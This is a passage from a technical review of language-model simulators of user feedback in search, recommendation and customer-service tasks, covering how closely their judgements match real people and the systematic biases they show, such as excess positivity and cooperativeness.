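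Several later systems still involve the user at one stage. *In-Browser Agents for Search Assistance* (2026) describes a browser extension that estimates the probability of each possible next search action, suggests the most likely one, and updates itself on the user's explicit response. In *FootprintRAG* (2026), users revise and confirm the retrieved evidence before the system writes a summary, and nine participants gave the confirmation step the highest possible rating. The summaries in *Generative AI Steering and Human Authoring* (2026) store only the edits that the user accepted and reapply them whenever the summary changes. In contrast, the model in *Personalized Deep Research* (2026) writes sub-queries from the user's profile and sends them out at once, without a manual step.

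A log that mixes the two kinds of feedback should at least mark which is which. Liang and colleagues at Adobe propose something similar for AI assistants. They would count the assistant's own use of a retrieved item separately from the user's later action on it, because only the user's action is independent confirmation. Each retrieval would get an identifier that any later export or edit carries. Adobe had not implemented these fields when they wrote in October 2026.

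### What developers have built since NExT-Search

NExT-Search was a proposal with no implementation or experiments, and nobody appears to have built Shadow User Mode as a whole since then.

The closest system comes from the Chinese search company Baidu. *From Ranked Documents to Reliable Contexts* (Zhong, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that stands in for missing user feedback after the search engine has written an answer. It splits the answer into factual claims, searches for evidence on each, and scores the answer on whether it meets the user's need, whether the facts hold up and, for open-ended questions, whether it covers enough perspectives. If any score is too low, the simulator writes another search query to fill the gap, and the engine tries again. Once an answer passes, the simulator grades each document from 0 to 4 for its contribution, which gives the ranking model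 the document-level signal that clicks used to supply.

Replacing click-based training with this feedback raised the share of answers that passed an automatic check by 4.2 percentage points. In blind comparisons, human annotators preferred the new answers more often than the old ones, by a margin of 4.8% of all comparisons. The human result is stronger evidence because the automatic check is itself a language model, though the annotators were judging on behalf of users. The simulator has no user profile, so it is a generic judge in this report's terms. The results show that stage-by-stage feedback from a model can improve a working search engine, but not whether adding a profile would help.

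Zhong and colleagues also report a failure in which several web pages repeated the same invented quotation from a Chinese education commentator. A claim check like the simulator's can count such repetition as independent confirmation, which could lead to high grades for the pages that spread the error.

### Turning a judgement into a number

The most direct way to get a number from a language model is to ask for one. An early case is *Generative Explore-Exploit* (2024), which improves the questions that a shopping site suggests to its visitors. GPT-4 scores each suggested question from 1 to 10 for an invented type of shopper, such as one who cares mainly about price. These are groups, with no individual histories behind them. A formula then converts the scores into simulated clicks:

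P(click on i) = e^(rᵢ/T) / (e^(R/T) + Σₖ e^(rₖ/T))

Here rᵢ is the score of option i, and the sum runs over all the options displayed. T (set to 1.5) controls how random the choice is, and R (set to 11) is a fixed score for clicking nothing. If three hotels had scores of 9, 7 and 4, the simulated traveller would click on them 20%, 5% and 1% of the time, and on none of them 74% of the time. The traveller would click on one of the hotels 61% of the time if all three scored 10, and 5% of the time if all three scored 5.

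The rejection score lets the simulated user choose nothing, which Wei and colleagues' definition does not allow. The researchers set the score to 11 because that gave plausible click rates and left room for improvement, rather than estimating it from real clicks. The simulated rates are therefore useful for comparing options but are weak evidence of how many people would really click.

In each round, the system simulated 5,000 interactions, dropped the question with the lowest click rate, and had GPT-4 write new candidates. After 15 rounds, the click rate had risen by more than 11 percentage points when all shoppers were of one type. Human annotators, judging on behalf of the invented shoppers, preferred the final questions to the first ones in 22 of 25 comparisons. However, GPT-4 scored each question only once per type of shopper, so with one type and a pool of five questions, all 5,000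 clicks in a round came from the same five scores. Simulating more clicks would therefore reduce random variation but would not correct errors in the scores.

A developer can also use the model's answer probabilities as the reward. The model might give "yes" a probability of 0.7 when asked whether the traveller would approve of the near hotel, which makes the reward 0.7. For a grade, the developer multiplies each possible grade by its probability and adds the results. Probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for grades 2, 3 and 4 give 3.6.

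Estimating the probability from repeated runs is less precise. Seven approvals in ten runs suggest 0.7, but chance could easily have produced five or nine. More runs reduce this noise but do not correct a mistake that every run shares, such as a profile that omits the 15 cheaper bookings. The order of the options can also sway a model, so Zhong and colleagues have their model grade the documents in several random orders.

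A forced yes or no discards the simulator's uncertainty. Suppose the simulator has learned, correctly, that the traveller takes the near hotel 70% of the time. If it always returns its most likely answer, 50 judgements will produce 50 approvals of the near hotel, where the real record has 35. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 will also produce the same label. Kruff and colleagues used this setting for their relevance labels. Drawing answers at random in proportion to their probabilities would restore the 70% over many judgements, and logging the probability itself keeps the uncertainty in every record. Both methods depend on the probabilities being accurate for the person.

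### Critiques that guide the next attempt

The trained system cannot work out from a single number what to change. In an example from *More Than a Score* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026), one recommender offers finance books to a reader of fantasy novels, and another offers novels the reader has already finished. Both get the same low reward, although they need different corrections.

VerRec is a form of reinforcement learning with verbalised feedback, meaning feedback in words. The recommender reads a user's history and proposes up to eight items. For each one, a simulator built on a general language model reads the user's ten latest ratings, summaries of what the user liked and disliked, and up to ten reviews of the item by other people. It then writes a rating from 1 to 5 and a short review in the user's voice. The recommender reads its proposal together with this review and proposes again.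 In one example, it suggested *Twilight* to a reader of *The Hobbit* and the Harry Potter books. The simulated user gave it 2 out of 5 and asked for less romance and more adventure, and the recommender switched to *The Lightning Thief*.

A proposal, original or revised, earns a point only if it matches the item the user actually chose next, whether or not the simulator approves of it. A wrong proposal incurs a penalty, which is larger if the recommender had ranked it highly. A misleading review can therefore waste an attempt but cannot earn a reward by itself. Training also teaches the recommender to produce the successful revisions directly from the user's history, so the finished system runs without the simulator.

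Chen and colleagues compared VerRec with a recommender that started from the same model and learned from numerical rewards alone. On Amazon data for phones and accessories, VerRec put the right item in its top ten in 5.25% of cases, compared with 4.77% for the other recommender. The figures were 2.79% and 2.47% for baby products, and 6.23% and 5.87% for books. VerRec took 1.47 times as long to train on the phone data.

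Further tests on the phone data suggest that the content of the critique matters. Replacing it with "I like it" or "I do not like it" worked about as well as no feedback. Replacing it with another user's review of the same item was worse than no feedback, and so was using the simulator from *MGFRec* (2025), an earlier method with written feedback. That simulator's predicted ratings were also less accurate.

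Chen and colleagues tested whether the recommender could predict choices already in the Amazon data, so a book the reader would have loved but never bought counted as a mistake. No real users judged the result, and Chen and colleagues leave critiques from real people to future work.

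## How well simulated judgements match the real person

Models predict average judgements well, at least when developers use them to compare finished systems, but the evidence that they can predict one person's judgements is much weaker. Accurate averages are enough for a search company comparing two rankings, but an assistant that learns from one traveller's simulated feedback needs judgements that are right for that traveller.

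### Accuracy, kappa and the most common answer

The simplest measure of fidelity is accuracy, the share of cases in which the simulator gives the same answer as the person. A useless simulator can still have high accuracy. The invented traveller chose the hotel near the venue in 35 of 50 bookings, so a program that always answers "near the venue" is right 70% of the time without reading anything about the hotels.

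Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement, and pₑ is the chance agreement, which is how often two judges would match if their answers were unrelated but each kept to their usual mix of answers. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the program that always answers "near", pₒ and pₑ are both 0.70, so kappa is 0. A simulator that correctly predicts 30 of the 35 near bookings and 10 of the 15 cheaper ones has a pₒ of 0.80, a pₑ of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.52.

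A simulator that answers at random, but says "near" 70% of the time, would be right in only 58% of cases, again with a kappa of 0. It would reproduce the traveller's overall mix of bookings but could not predict which trips they would book the cheaper hotel for.

A simulator of one person therefore has to beat that person's own most common answer. The crowd's most common answer is much easier to beat. In the earlier example, 40% of all travellers choose the near hotel, so the crowd's usual answer is the cheaper one, which is right for this traveller only 30% of the time. A simulator that learned only that this traveller usually prefers the near hotel would be right 70% of the time. That is real personalisation, but a simple count of the traveller's past bookings would achieve it too.

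For star ratings, researchers often report the average absolute difference between the simulated and real ratings. For rankings of systems, they use a rank correlation such as Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. A tau of 0.90 means that 5% of the pairs are in opposite orders.

People also contradict themselves, which limits how accurate any simulator can be. Suppose that for each pair of hotels the traveller has a favourite and books it 90% of the time. Asked twice, the traveller would give the same answer in 82% of cases (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The best possible simulator would always name the favourite and be right 90% of the time. Some studies divide a simulator's accuracy by the person's agreement with themselves. This is a fair adjustment, although a very good simulator could then score above 100%. Most of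 the studies below did not ask anyone the same question twice, so the highest accuracy a simulator could reach in them is unknown.

### Generic judges of search results

The strongest results come from generic judges that label search results. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2023) describes how Microsoft's Bing uses them. Bing collected careful feedback from real searchers about their own searches, chose the model and prompt that agreed best with it, and then had the model label results at scale. These labels matched the searchers' feedback better than those of any group of human raters in the comparison, including trained and closely monitored ones.

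They also ran a public test on 3,000 pairs of queries and documents from a 2004 collection from TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations. The collection's assessors had written the queries themselves. An in-house version of GPT-4 with the plainest prompt reached a kappa of 0.38. Telling the model it was a search quality rater lowered this to 0.32. Paraphrasing a prompt also changed performance unpredictably. They concluded that models can be as accurate as human labellers, but that developers still need a small set of labels from real searchers to choose the prompt.

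UMBRELA is an open tool that reproduces the Bing approach. At TREC in 2024, Upadhyay and colleagues used its relevance labels to rank 75 search systems and compared that ranking with one based on human labels. Kendall's tau between the two rankings was 0.89, and they concluded that UMBRELA's labels could replace manual ones.

Clarke and Dietz (2024) disagreed in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, pointing out that bad systems are easy to tell from good ones, which raises tau. Among the 20 best systems, tau was only 0.51, so the two rankings disagreed on about one pair in four. The labels were therefore least reliable for the comparison researchers usually care about, which is whether a new system beats the best existing ones. Human assessors had judged only 27 queries, so some of the disagreement may be noise, but such a small sample also weakens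 the case for replacing human assessors.

They also object that a judge of relevance is itself a ranking method. They quote the information-retrieval researcher Ian Soboroff: "Retrieval and evaluation are the same problem." If a model can label documents for the test, a competitor can use a similar model to sort its results, and systems that agree with the model will then score higher. Clarke's team demonstrated this with a system that used GPT-4o's judgements to order its results. It ranked fifth when scored by UMBRELA and 28th when scored by people.

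Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every competitor did something similar, by sorting each system's results with UMBRELA's own labels. This also improved the results by human standards, so the labels are useful for building search engines, but they stopped working as a test. Twelve systems scored above 0.95 out of 1 by UMBRELA's labels and between 0.68 and 0.72 by human ones. Among the top five systems, tau fell to −0.40, meaning the two rankings mostly disagreed. How well a judge matches humans before anyone optimises for it is therefore a poor guide to how well it matches them afterwards.

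Newer work has the same pattern of good averages and weaker single labels. *NormasTCU* (2026) compared human assessors with DeepSeek-3.2, GPT-5 mini and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4 on a Portuguese search collection, using a version of kappa that penalises near misses less than large errors. Kappa was 0.55 to 0.73 between human assessors and 0.32 to 0.53 between a model and a human. The models agreed with one another much more than with humans, at 0.63 to 0.91, though some of those pairs were the same model with two prompts. Taking the majority answer from several models would therefore keep many of the errors they share.

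*Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which model labels reproduced the ranking of systems on most measures. The labels did worse for individual topics, and in one study they failed to reproduce the ranking by precision, the share of the top ten documents that are relevant. According to *LLMs as Assessors* (2026), some researchers object that models miss fine distinctions in relevance that human judges make.

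These judges all had a query to work from, which a recommender's simulated users lack.

### From average clicks to single clicks

*LLMEvalRec* (Ma, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether simulated readers can stand in for real ones when a company compares news recommenders. Each simulated reader had a list of interests, a reading history and a level of activity. Claude 3 Sonnet or Mistral Large generated the reader's clicks, and a second step compared these with a small sample of real clicks to revise the prompt.

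Ma and colleagues' main result is a rank correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real scores. It covers only four recommenders, two of them the best and two among the weakest on real data, which makes them easy to rank. The paper also gives scores for nine recommenders, and across all nine the correlation works out at about 0.77 on AUC but only 0.40 on a measure that scores the order of the first ten articles. The simulated readers identified the two best recommenders on both measures. On the second, however, they put the worst recommender in fifth place and the one that came third with real readers' clicks in last place.

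Few simulators have been compared with a live service. In one such comparison, over a week in 2024, fewer than 1,000 internal users of a news service saw articles from either a rule-based ranker or one that learned from clicks. The learning ranker's click-through rate was 3.84%, against 2.92% for the rules, a gain of 31.5%. The learning ranker also did better in the simulation, by 8% to 35% depending on the measure. This is encouraging, though a random guess between two systems would be right half the time. On a separate set of customer data, the simulator put three recommenders in the right order but exaggerated the gaps between them. The second-best scored 46% higher than the weakest with simulated clicks and 8% higher with real ones. A developer could use such a simulator to decide which system to try next, but not to forecast the gain.

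The same simulated readers were poor at predicting single clicks. In the best version, only 20% of the simulated clicks fell on articles that the real reader had clicked, and the simulation missed 70% of the real clicks. Its accuracy was 82.7%. Together, these figures imply that real readers clicked about 9% of the articles, so a simulator that never clicked would have been about 91% accurate. They also give a kappa of roughly 0.15.

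A simulator can misjudge individual users and still rank recommenders correctly, because many errors cancel out. For example, if it rates every film half a point too high, its ratings are wrong for every user but the recommenders stay in the right order. *User Preference Induction with LLMs for Offline Top-N Recommendation Evaluation* (Otero, 2026) measured rating error and recommender ranking on the same judgements. Llama 4 Scout predicted film ratings for 500 users on a scale up to 5, using either the user's past ratings or an "induced preference profile", a written summary of tastes with instructions for judging. Its average error was 0.62 points with the raw ratings and 1.11 with the profile alone. Both versions still ranked 31 recommenders in almost exactly the same order as real ratings did (tau of 0.99 and 0.98 on one measure, 0.95 and 0.93 on another).

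Otero defends the errors as plausible because earlier research found that people are also inconsistent when they rate the same film twice. But the comparison lacks the obvious baseline of always predicting each user's average rating. The result also bears on the earlier question of how to condense a history, since the written profile here lost much of the information in the raw ratings.

Agreement fell when the model rated films that the users had never rated. Tau between the resulting ranking of recommenders and the one from real ratings alone was between 0.77 and 0.82. Otero argues that some change is desirable because ordinary tests treat every unrated film as one the user would dislike, which favours recommenders that stick to popular films. That is reasonable, but nobody can tell how much of the change is an improvement without real ratings for those films.

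### PersonaJudge: predicting 32 annotators

The most thorough study of individuals is *PERSONAJUDGE* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2026). In it, 32 professional annotators compared pairs of chatbot replies, choosing the better reply or marking the two as equal. They judged helpfulness in one task and harmlessness in the other. Each task had 21 annotators, ten of whom did both, and each annotator judged 100 pairs per task, which gives 4,200 judgements in total.

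The annotators then watched replays of their own sessions and explained their decisions aloud. The software had also logged their clicks, scrolling and pauses. For each person, 40 judgements supplied examples for the simulator's prompt and the other 60 were used to test it. The simulator predicted whether the person had a preference and, if so, which reply they preferred. He and colleagues tested it in 64 combinations of four types of example, four numbers of examples (one, two, four or eight) and four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and Amazon Nova Premier. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones might do better.

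A generic judge, given no examples, matched the individual annotator in 49.6% of helpfulness judgements and 45.2% of harmlessness judgements, compared with 33.3% expected from random guessing. Personal examples raised these rates only slightly, to 51.0% and 48.0% on average across all 64 settings.

He and colleagues then tested whether the gain came from learning about the person or just from seeing examples. They compared predictions based on a person's own examples with predictions based on the same number of other annotators' examples, using the same model. Predictions from the person's own examples scored 51.5% against 47.1% for helpfulness, and 47.7% against 45.0% for harmlessness, and both differences were statistically significant. For harmlessness, the advantage was absent with one example and grew with more, as expected if the model is learning about the person.

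The type of example mattered more than the model. Spoken explanations helped most, while logs of clicks and scrolling usually made predictions worse. The recommended setting was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with eight examples and their explanations. It reached 55.8% on helpfulness, 5.8 points above the same model without examples, and 58.1% on harmlessness, 9.9 points above. However, each judgement took the annotator about a minute, and explaining it took about five more.

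The more demanding baseline is each annotator's own most frequent answer. On average, the 64 settings scored 4.2 points above it on helpfulness and 1.9 points below it on harmlessness, and neither difference was significant. The recommended setting scored roughly eight or nine points above it. But that setting is one of the best of the 64 on the same judgements used to measure it, which inflates its result, and He and colleagues did not report a significance test for this comparison. They conclude that the method should complement simpler predictors, not replace them.

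Part of the gain probably comes from learning how often a person calls the replies equal. Annotators did this in 31% of helpfulness judgements and 44% of harmlessness judgements, but the generic judges almost never did. In the harmlessness task, examples raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy from 18% to 63% for one annotator and lowered it from 60% to 49% for another. Counting the first annotator's past answers would also show how often that person calls replies equal.

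There is some evidence that the simulator learned more than habits. He and colleagues looked at the roughly one-fifth of cases where an annotator disagreed with the majority of the three people who had judged that pair. The simulator matched the dissenter in 37% of these cases on harmlessness and 36% on helpfulness. Always predicting the majority answer would score zero here, as they stress, but a random guess among three answers would score 33%. Their better evidence is that the simulator was 12 to 15 percentage points more likely to depart from the majority when the annotator did.

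People who often dissented were harder to simulate. On helpfulness, so were people who often saw no difference, and average accuracy for individual annotators ranged from 39% to 66%. The difficulty of simulating dissenters is a problem for personalisation, because a generic judge serves them worst and they would therefore gain most from a personal simulator.

Dong, Hu and Collier had already found such predictions unreliable in a 2024 study of personalised judges. They attribute this to persona descriptions that are too sparse or simple to predict what someone will prefer in a particular task. Agreement was much higher, above 80% on two-way choices, when they kept only the cases the model rated as certain.

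### MyScholarQA: would the researcher like it?

Interviews with users of MyScholarQA, the literature-report tool described earlier, gave a similar result. Balepur and colleagues watched 21 researchers use it for 90 minutes each. The researchers rated the statements in their inferred profiles, the proposed ways to tailor a report, and how well the finished report followed those proposals. They were satisfied with 73% of these outputs.

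Balepur and colleagues then asked four off-the-shelf judge models to predict which outputs each researcher had liked. The judges received the same material the researcher had seen, including the papers the researcher had chosen, plus six worked examples and a definition of the fault to look for. The test set paired each disliked output with two liked ones, so always answering "liked" would have been right two times out of three. No judge did significantly better than that for any of the faults tested. Using fewer examples or asking a simpler question without the definitions made little difference.

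Some of the tests used as few as 50 or so examples, so a judge with slight skill could have missed significance. The failure is still informative, because models did well on impersonal questions about the same outputs. When Balepur and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether a statement contradicted the papers it cited, it agreed with a human checker 88% of the time, after some revision of the prompts. It was harder to predict whether the researcher cared about a correct statement. Some researchers rejected a statement that was true of their papers but unimportant to them. Others rejected a proposal because they did not trust the tool to carry it out. A list of papers would not reveal either reason.

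Few studies would catch a mismatch between simulated judgements and the real person's. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalised language models from a major 2025 conference. Eighteen used language models as judges, but only ten of those checked whether the judges were reliable. Only two of the 31 ran studies with the actual users.

### Why the podcast judge looked better

*Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge* (Fabbri, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a study at Spotify, reached a more hopeful conclusion. GPT-4.1 used 90 days of each person's listening to write a profile of their topics, habits and preferred formats, then judged podcast episodes for that person. The 47 participants rated 277 episodes themselves and chose between two three-episode lists from different recommenders.

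GPT-4.1 picked the same list as the listener in 66% of cases when it read the listener's profile and 62% when it read the full listening history. A simple comparison of text similarity matched the listener's choice in 51%. For single episodes, the judge had a 64% chance of scoring an episode the listener liked above one they did not, compared with 50% for guessing. It did about equally well with the profile and the full history. The judge also tended to be too generous, and in 17% of its verdicts it approved an episode that the listener had not.

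Fabbri and colleagues didn't compare the judge with a baseline that always picks the most common answer. Based on the reported counts, 24 of the 47 listeners appear to have preferred the same recommender, so always picking that one would have been right about 51% of the time. The table compares the studies using this kind of baseline. Some of the baselines are inferred from the published figures.

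| Study and models | What the model predicted | Accuracy | Always the most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabbri and colleagues, GPT-4.1 | Which of two podcast lists a listener prefers | 66% | about 51% |
| He and colleagues, average of four models | Which reply an annotator finds more helpful | 51.0% | 46.8% |
| He and colleagues, average of four models | Which reply an annotator finds more harmless | 48.0% | 49.9% |
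| Balepur and colleagues, four judges | Whether a researcher liked an output | no better than the baseline | 67% |
| Ma and colleagues, Claude 3 Sonnet | Whether a reader clicked a news article | 82.7% | about 91% |

The podcast judge still beats the baseline, but it was tested on only 47 choices. A rough 95% interval around its 66% runs from 52% to 79%, so its advantage could be almost nothing or very large.

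The task also made it easier to match the real person's judgements. Someone who has spent three months listening to programmes about space will probably like another one, and the two recommenders differed enough to produce distinguishable lists. MyScholarQA's judges had a harder task because they had to separate outputs that one tool had already tailored to the same researcher. One of the two liked outputs in each group was also chosen to resemble the disliked one in style.

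The kind of data differs too. A listening history records the behaviour the judge had to predict, whereas a set of papers shows what a researcher works on but not what they want from a report or how they react to a machine's guesses about them. Relevant data did not guarantee success, though. PersonaJudge had the annotator's earlier judgements on the same task and still did only about as well as always guessing their most common answer. Some podcast listeners also told Fabbri and colleagues that they cared about a familiar host or the tone of a show, which their profiles had left out.

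For the invented traveller, this suggests that a simulator would be more useful for choosing between a beach resort and a conference hotel than between two similar hotels near the venue. Training often depends on close choices like the second, because an assistant that has already learned the traveller's broad preferences will mostly produce similar candidates.

### Digital twins from interviews and surveys

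Another approach is the "digital twin", a simulator that receives one person's long interview or survey and answers new questions as that person would.

In work first released in 2024, Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed about 1,000 Americans for two hours each and had GPT-4o play each of them. The simulations matched about 69% of their person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll. The people themselves matched about 81% of their own earlier answers when asked again two weeks later. The widely quoted figure of 85% is the ratio of these two numbers. Simulations given only a person's demographic details reached 71% on the same scale, so the interview closed about half of the remaining gap to 100%.

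Later tests by Olivier Toubia, Tianyi Peng and colleagues were less favourable. They built twins of about 2,000 Americans from each person's answers to some 500 questions, then ran 19 new studies with both the people and the twins. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between the twins' answers and the real people's answers averaged only about 0.2. This correlation measures how well the twins predict who will answer higher and who lower. Accuracy can be high even when twins predict these differences poorly, if most people give the same answer. The detailed personal data helped the twins predict the differences between people, but barely improved their predictions of each person's exact answers.

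## Systematic errors of simulated users

Errors that consistently favour one kind of output are harmful because training on them leads the model to produce more of that kind. Random errors do limited harm because they largely cancel out over thousands of judgements.

Using several simulators only partly solves the problem, because they share many of their errors, as the models that judged Portuguese search results seemed to. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) had six language models answer 60 survey questions as people from 12 countries and compared the results with real surveys. The six models had 58% of the variance in their errors in common. About two-thirds of this shared error was the same in every country, which made it possible to correct. For each question, Zerhoudi averaged the error across seven countries and subtracted it from the predictions for the other five, which reduced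 the mean error from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points. The correction requires real answers from some people, and Zerhoudi tested it on whole populations, not individuals.

### Too positive and too cooperative

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun et al., 2026) compares simulated customers with real people on τ-bench, a test of customer-service assistants. A customer with a set goal, such as booking a one-way flight from New York to Seattle, chats with an assistant that can look up and change bookings or orders. Normally a language model plays the customer. Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 people to play the customer instead, covering each of 165 tasks three times, and asked them to rate the assistant after each conversation. They then ran 31 simulators through the same tasks with the same assistant, GPT-5.2.

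They summarise how closely a simulator resembles people in the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100·(1 − ECE) + 100·(1 − MAE)) / 6

D1 to D4 each cover one aspect of the customer's behaviour and average the scores for several simple features, such as the share of messages with three words or fewer. If M is the simulator's value for a feature and H is the human value, the score is 100 · 2·min(M, H) / (M + H). People wrote 29% of their messages in three words or fewer and GPT-4o wrote 1%, so GPT-4o scores about 7 on that feature. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the assistant's success rate with simulated customers and with real ones, across five levels of task difficulty. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between the simulator's ratings and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

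The table compares the best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, with people. The human scores are below 100 because they come from comparing groups of participants with one another.

| Part of the index | What it compares | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style (D1) | Length, politeness and variety of messages | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| Information (D2) | How much the customer reveals, and how early | 97.9 | 86.6 |
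| Clarification (D3) | Uncertainty, questions and pushback | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| Reaction to errors (D4) | Frustration, accusations and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Task outcomes (from ECE) | How often the assistant succeeds | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings (from MAE) | Scores given to the assistant | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| User-Sim Index | Average of the six | 92.7 | 76.0 |

The ratings matter most for simulated feedback, and no simulator came close to people on them. Claude 3 Haiku had the best rating score, 78.3, but the lowest score of all 31 simulators for communication style. A model's skill at acting like a user is therefore a poor guide to its skill at judging like one, and an average of the two can hide a serious weakness in either.

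Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-5.1 overestimated how human-like the assistant seemed by 55% of the rating scale, and the assistant's overall performance by 18%. It was also much more willing than the participants to use the assistant again, but slightly stricter about whether the assistant had completed the task. The inflation therefore affected ratings of the experience of the conversation, which GPT-5.1 had only read and not taken part in as the participants had.

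Simulated customers were also easier to serve. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15% for people, and tended to give all the relevant details at the start. When the assistant retrieved the wrong flight booking, a real participant repeated "Wrong reservation", while GPT-4o apologised and suggested another way forward. The assistant completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. It completed fewer tasks with the four simulators fine-tuned for human-like behaviour than with people, probably because these simulators struggled to follow the task instructions.

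More capable models were not reliably better simulators. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7 on the index and the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 61.7, while Claude Opus 4 scored lower than Claude 3 Haiku. Only OpenAI's models tended to improve with capability. The comparison did not include the newest models, but this pattern gives little reason to expect that capability alone will solve the problem.

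Instructions did not fix these errors either. On 50 tasks, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5 mini to reveal information gradually, push back, and show frustration after errors. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people on those tasks, but it hedged too much and its index score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. The index is limited because it relies partly on word lists and compares averages across many people, and because the participants were Americans paid to pursue a goal someone else had given them.

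Studies that assign people a task could miss an important difference between real and simulated users, because a person told to buy a flight never decides against buying one. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) avoided this by using 2,790 real conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. At several points in a conversation, Chen gave a simulator the real exchange so far and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

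The simulator reproduced the eventual buyers almost exactly but made non-buyers too receptive. Non-buyers expressed resistance in 25.1% of their real messages and 13.5% of the simulated ones, while the share of messages weighing up the purchase rose from 21.9% to 40.1%. A simulator from a different model family made the same error. After a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones, so pressure looked more effective than it was. When Chen told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient, its average error fell to a fifth, but mostly because it now made the buyers too reluctant, and it still did not predict which customers would lose interest.

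Chen attributes the error to training that rewards language models for being helpful and engaged, and to training data that contains few messages from people who drift away. This explanation is plausible, but Chen did not test it. It would also explain the results of *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025), which gave 146 people and simulated users planning tasks such as trips, recipes and gifts. Simulated users gave positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations and real people in 25.1%, with most people giving none at all. Simulated users promised to follow the assistant's advice in 95.6% of conversations, and people in 13.6%. On a scale from 0 to 2, simulated users rated the practical usefulness of the advice 1.997 on average, and people 1.57. Some of the gap in ratings may arise because people talked to models from several companies and simulated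 users only to GPT models, but this could hardly explain the difference in promises.

Cooperation also affects how simulators disagree. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) compares real and simulated replies at the same points in real chats. Real users push back more when the assistant challenges something they have said. One GPT simulator changed its behaviour far less when challenged, and objected mainly when the assistant was factually wrong. It even corrected the position it was supposed to hold. A second GPT simulator and two Claude simulators came closer to real users, and a prompt that limited what the first simulator knew restored much of the missing reaction. A simulator that knows too much can give unrealistic feedback, because a real user with a mistaken belief may dislike a correct answer.

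### Ignoring how often people say no

A simulator can also be too positive because it has no information on base rates, or how often people take an action overall. Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) studied this at Netflix in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*. Their judge predicted whether a person would play something from a row of recommended titles or skip the row, given the person's recent viewing, the time and the device. If someone played a title, its row counted as a "play" and the rows they had scrolled past above it counted as "skips". The test set contained equal numbers of plays and skips.

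An untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, predicted a play 3.01 times as often as a skip. In 100 rows with 50 real plays, it would predict about 75, so at least 25 of those predictions would be wrong. Asking the model whether the person would *skip* worsened the imbalance to 20 to 1. Ziabari and colleagues tried ten prompts, and the best asked for a short explanation before the answer. It brought the ratio to 0.79 but raised the macro-F1 score, which gives plays and skips equal weight, by only 4.2%. Most of the more elaborate prompts did worse than the plain one, and a prompt about viewing habits produced a ratio of 34.

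A person's history usually supports predicting either a play or a skip. Ziabari and colleagues had a stronger model write an argument for each outcome for every row. After they discarded every pair in which either argument contained a factual error, 960 of 1,246 pairs remained. In one example, a viewer's recent light and romantic choices suggested a play, but their longer history favoured intense drama, which suggested a skip, and the viewer skipped. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence that a judge is right, since the model could have written an equally good one for the opposite verdict.

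To teach the small model which argument tends to be correct, Ziabari and colleagues fine-tuned it on real behaviour in two steps, much as UserMirrorer does. They used arguments that matched what people had done, then pairs of matching and opposing arguments. The ratio of plays to skips fell to 1.05. The macro-F1 score rose 32.2% above the untrained model's and matched that of Netflix's production model, which relies on many hand-built features. The arguments contributed little to this gain, since the same two steps with bare "play" and "skip" answers gave a gain of 30.6%.

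This correction applies to one task and one mix of answers. On a real homepage, people probably skip more rows than they play from, so a judge that predicts plays and skips about equally often would still approve too many rows. Ziabari and colleagues do not report how well the corrected ratio holds for individual viewers, some of whom play almost anything while others scroll for a long time.

### Traits that leak into preferences

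Developers often add traits to a simulator's profile to make it behave more like a particular person. Agent4Rec's activity trait, for instance, should affect how many pages a user browses but not what they like. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences*, switched simulated users from low to high activity while leaving their tastes unchanged. Each user saw a list of 20 films or CDs, four to a page, with the best matches first.

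With half of the films well matched to the user, an Agent4Rec user browsed an average of 1.0 page when its activity trait was set to low and 3.1 pages when it was set to high. That was the intended effect, but the user's satisfaction score also rose from 3.18 to 7.44. When only one film in ten was a good match, the highly active user still gave 6.51, about twice the score of the inactive user with the better list. Activity therefore affected satisfaction more than the quality of the recommendations did. Changing Agent4Rec's other two traits, conformity and variety of taste, barely affected satisfaction. A second simulator, SimUSER, showed the same problem with activity.

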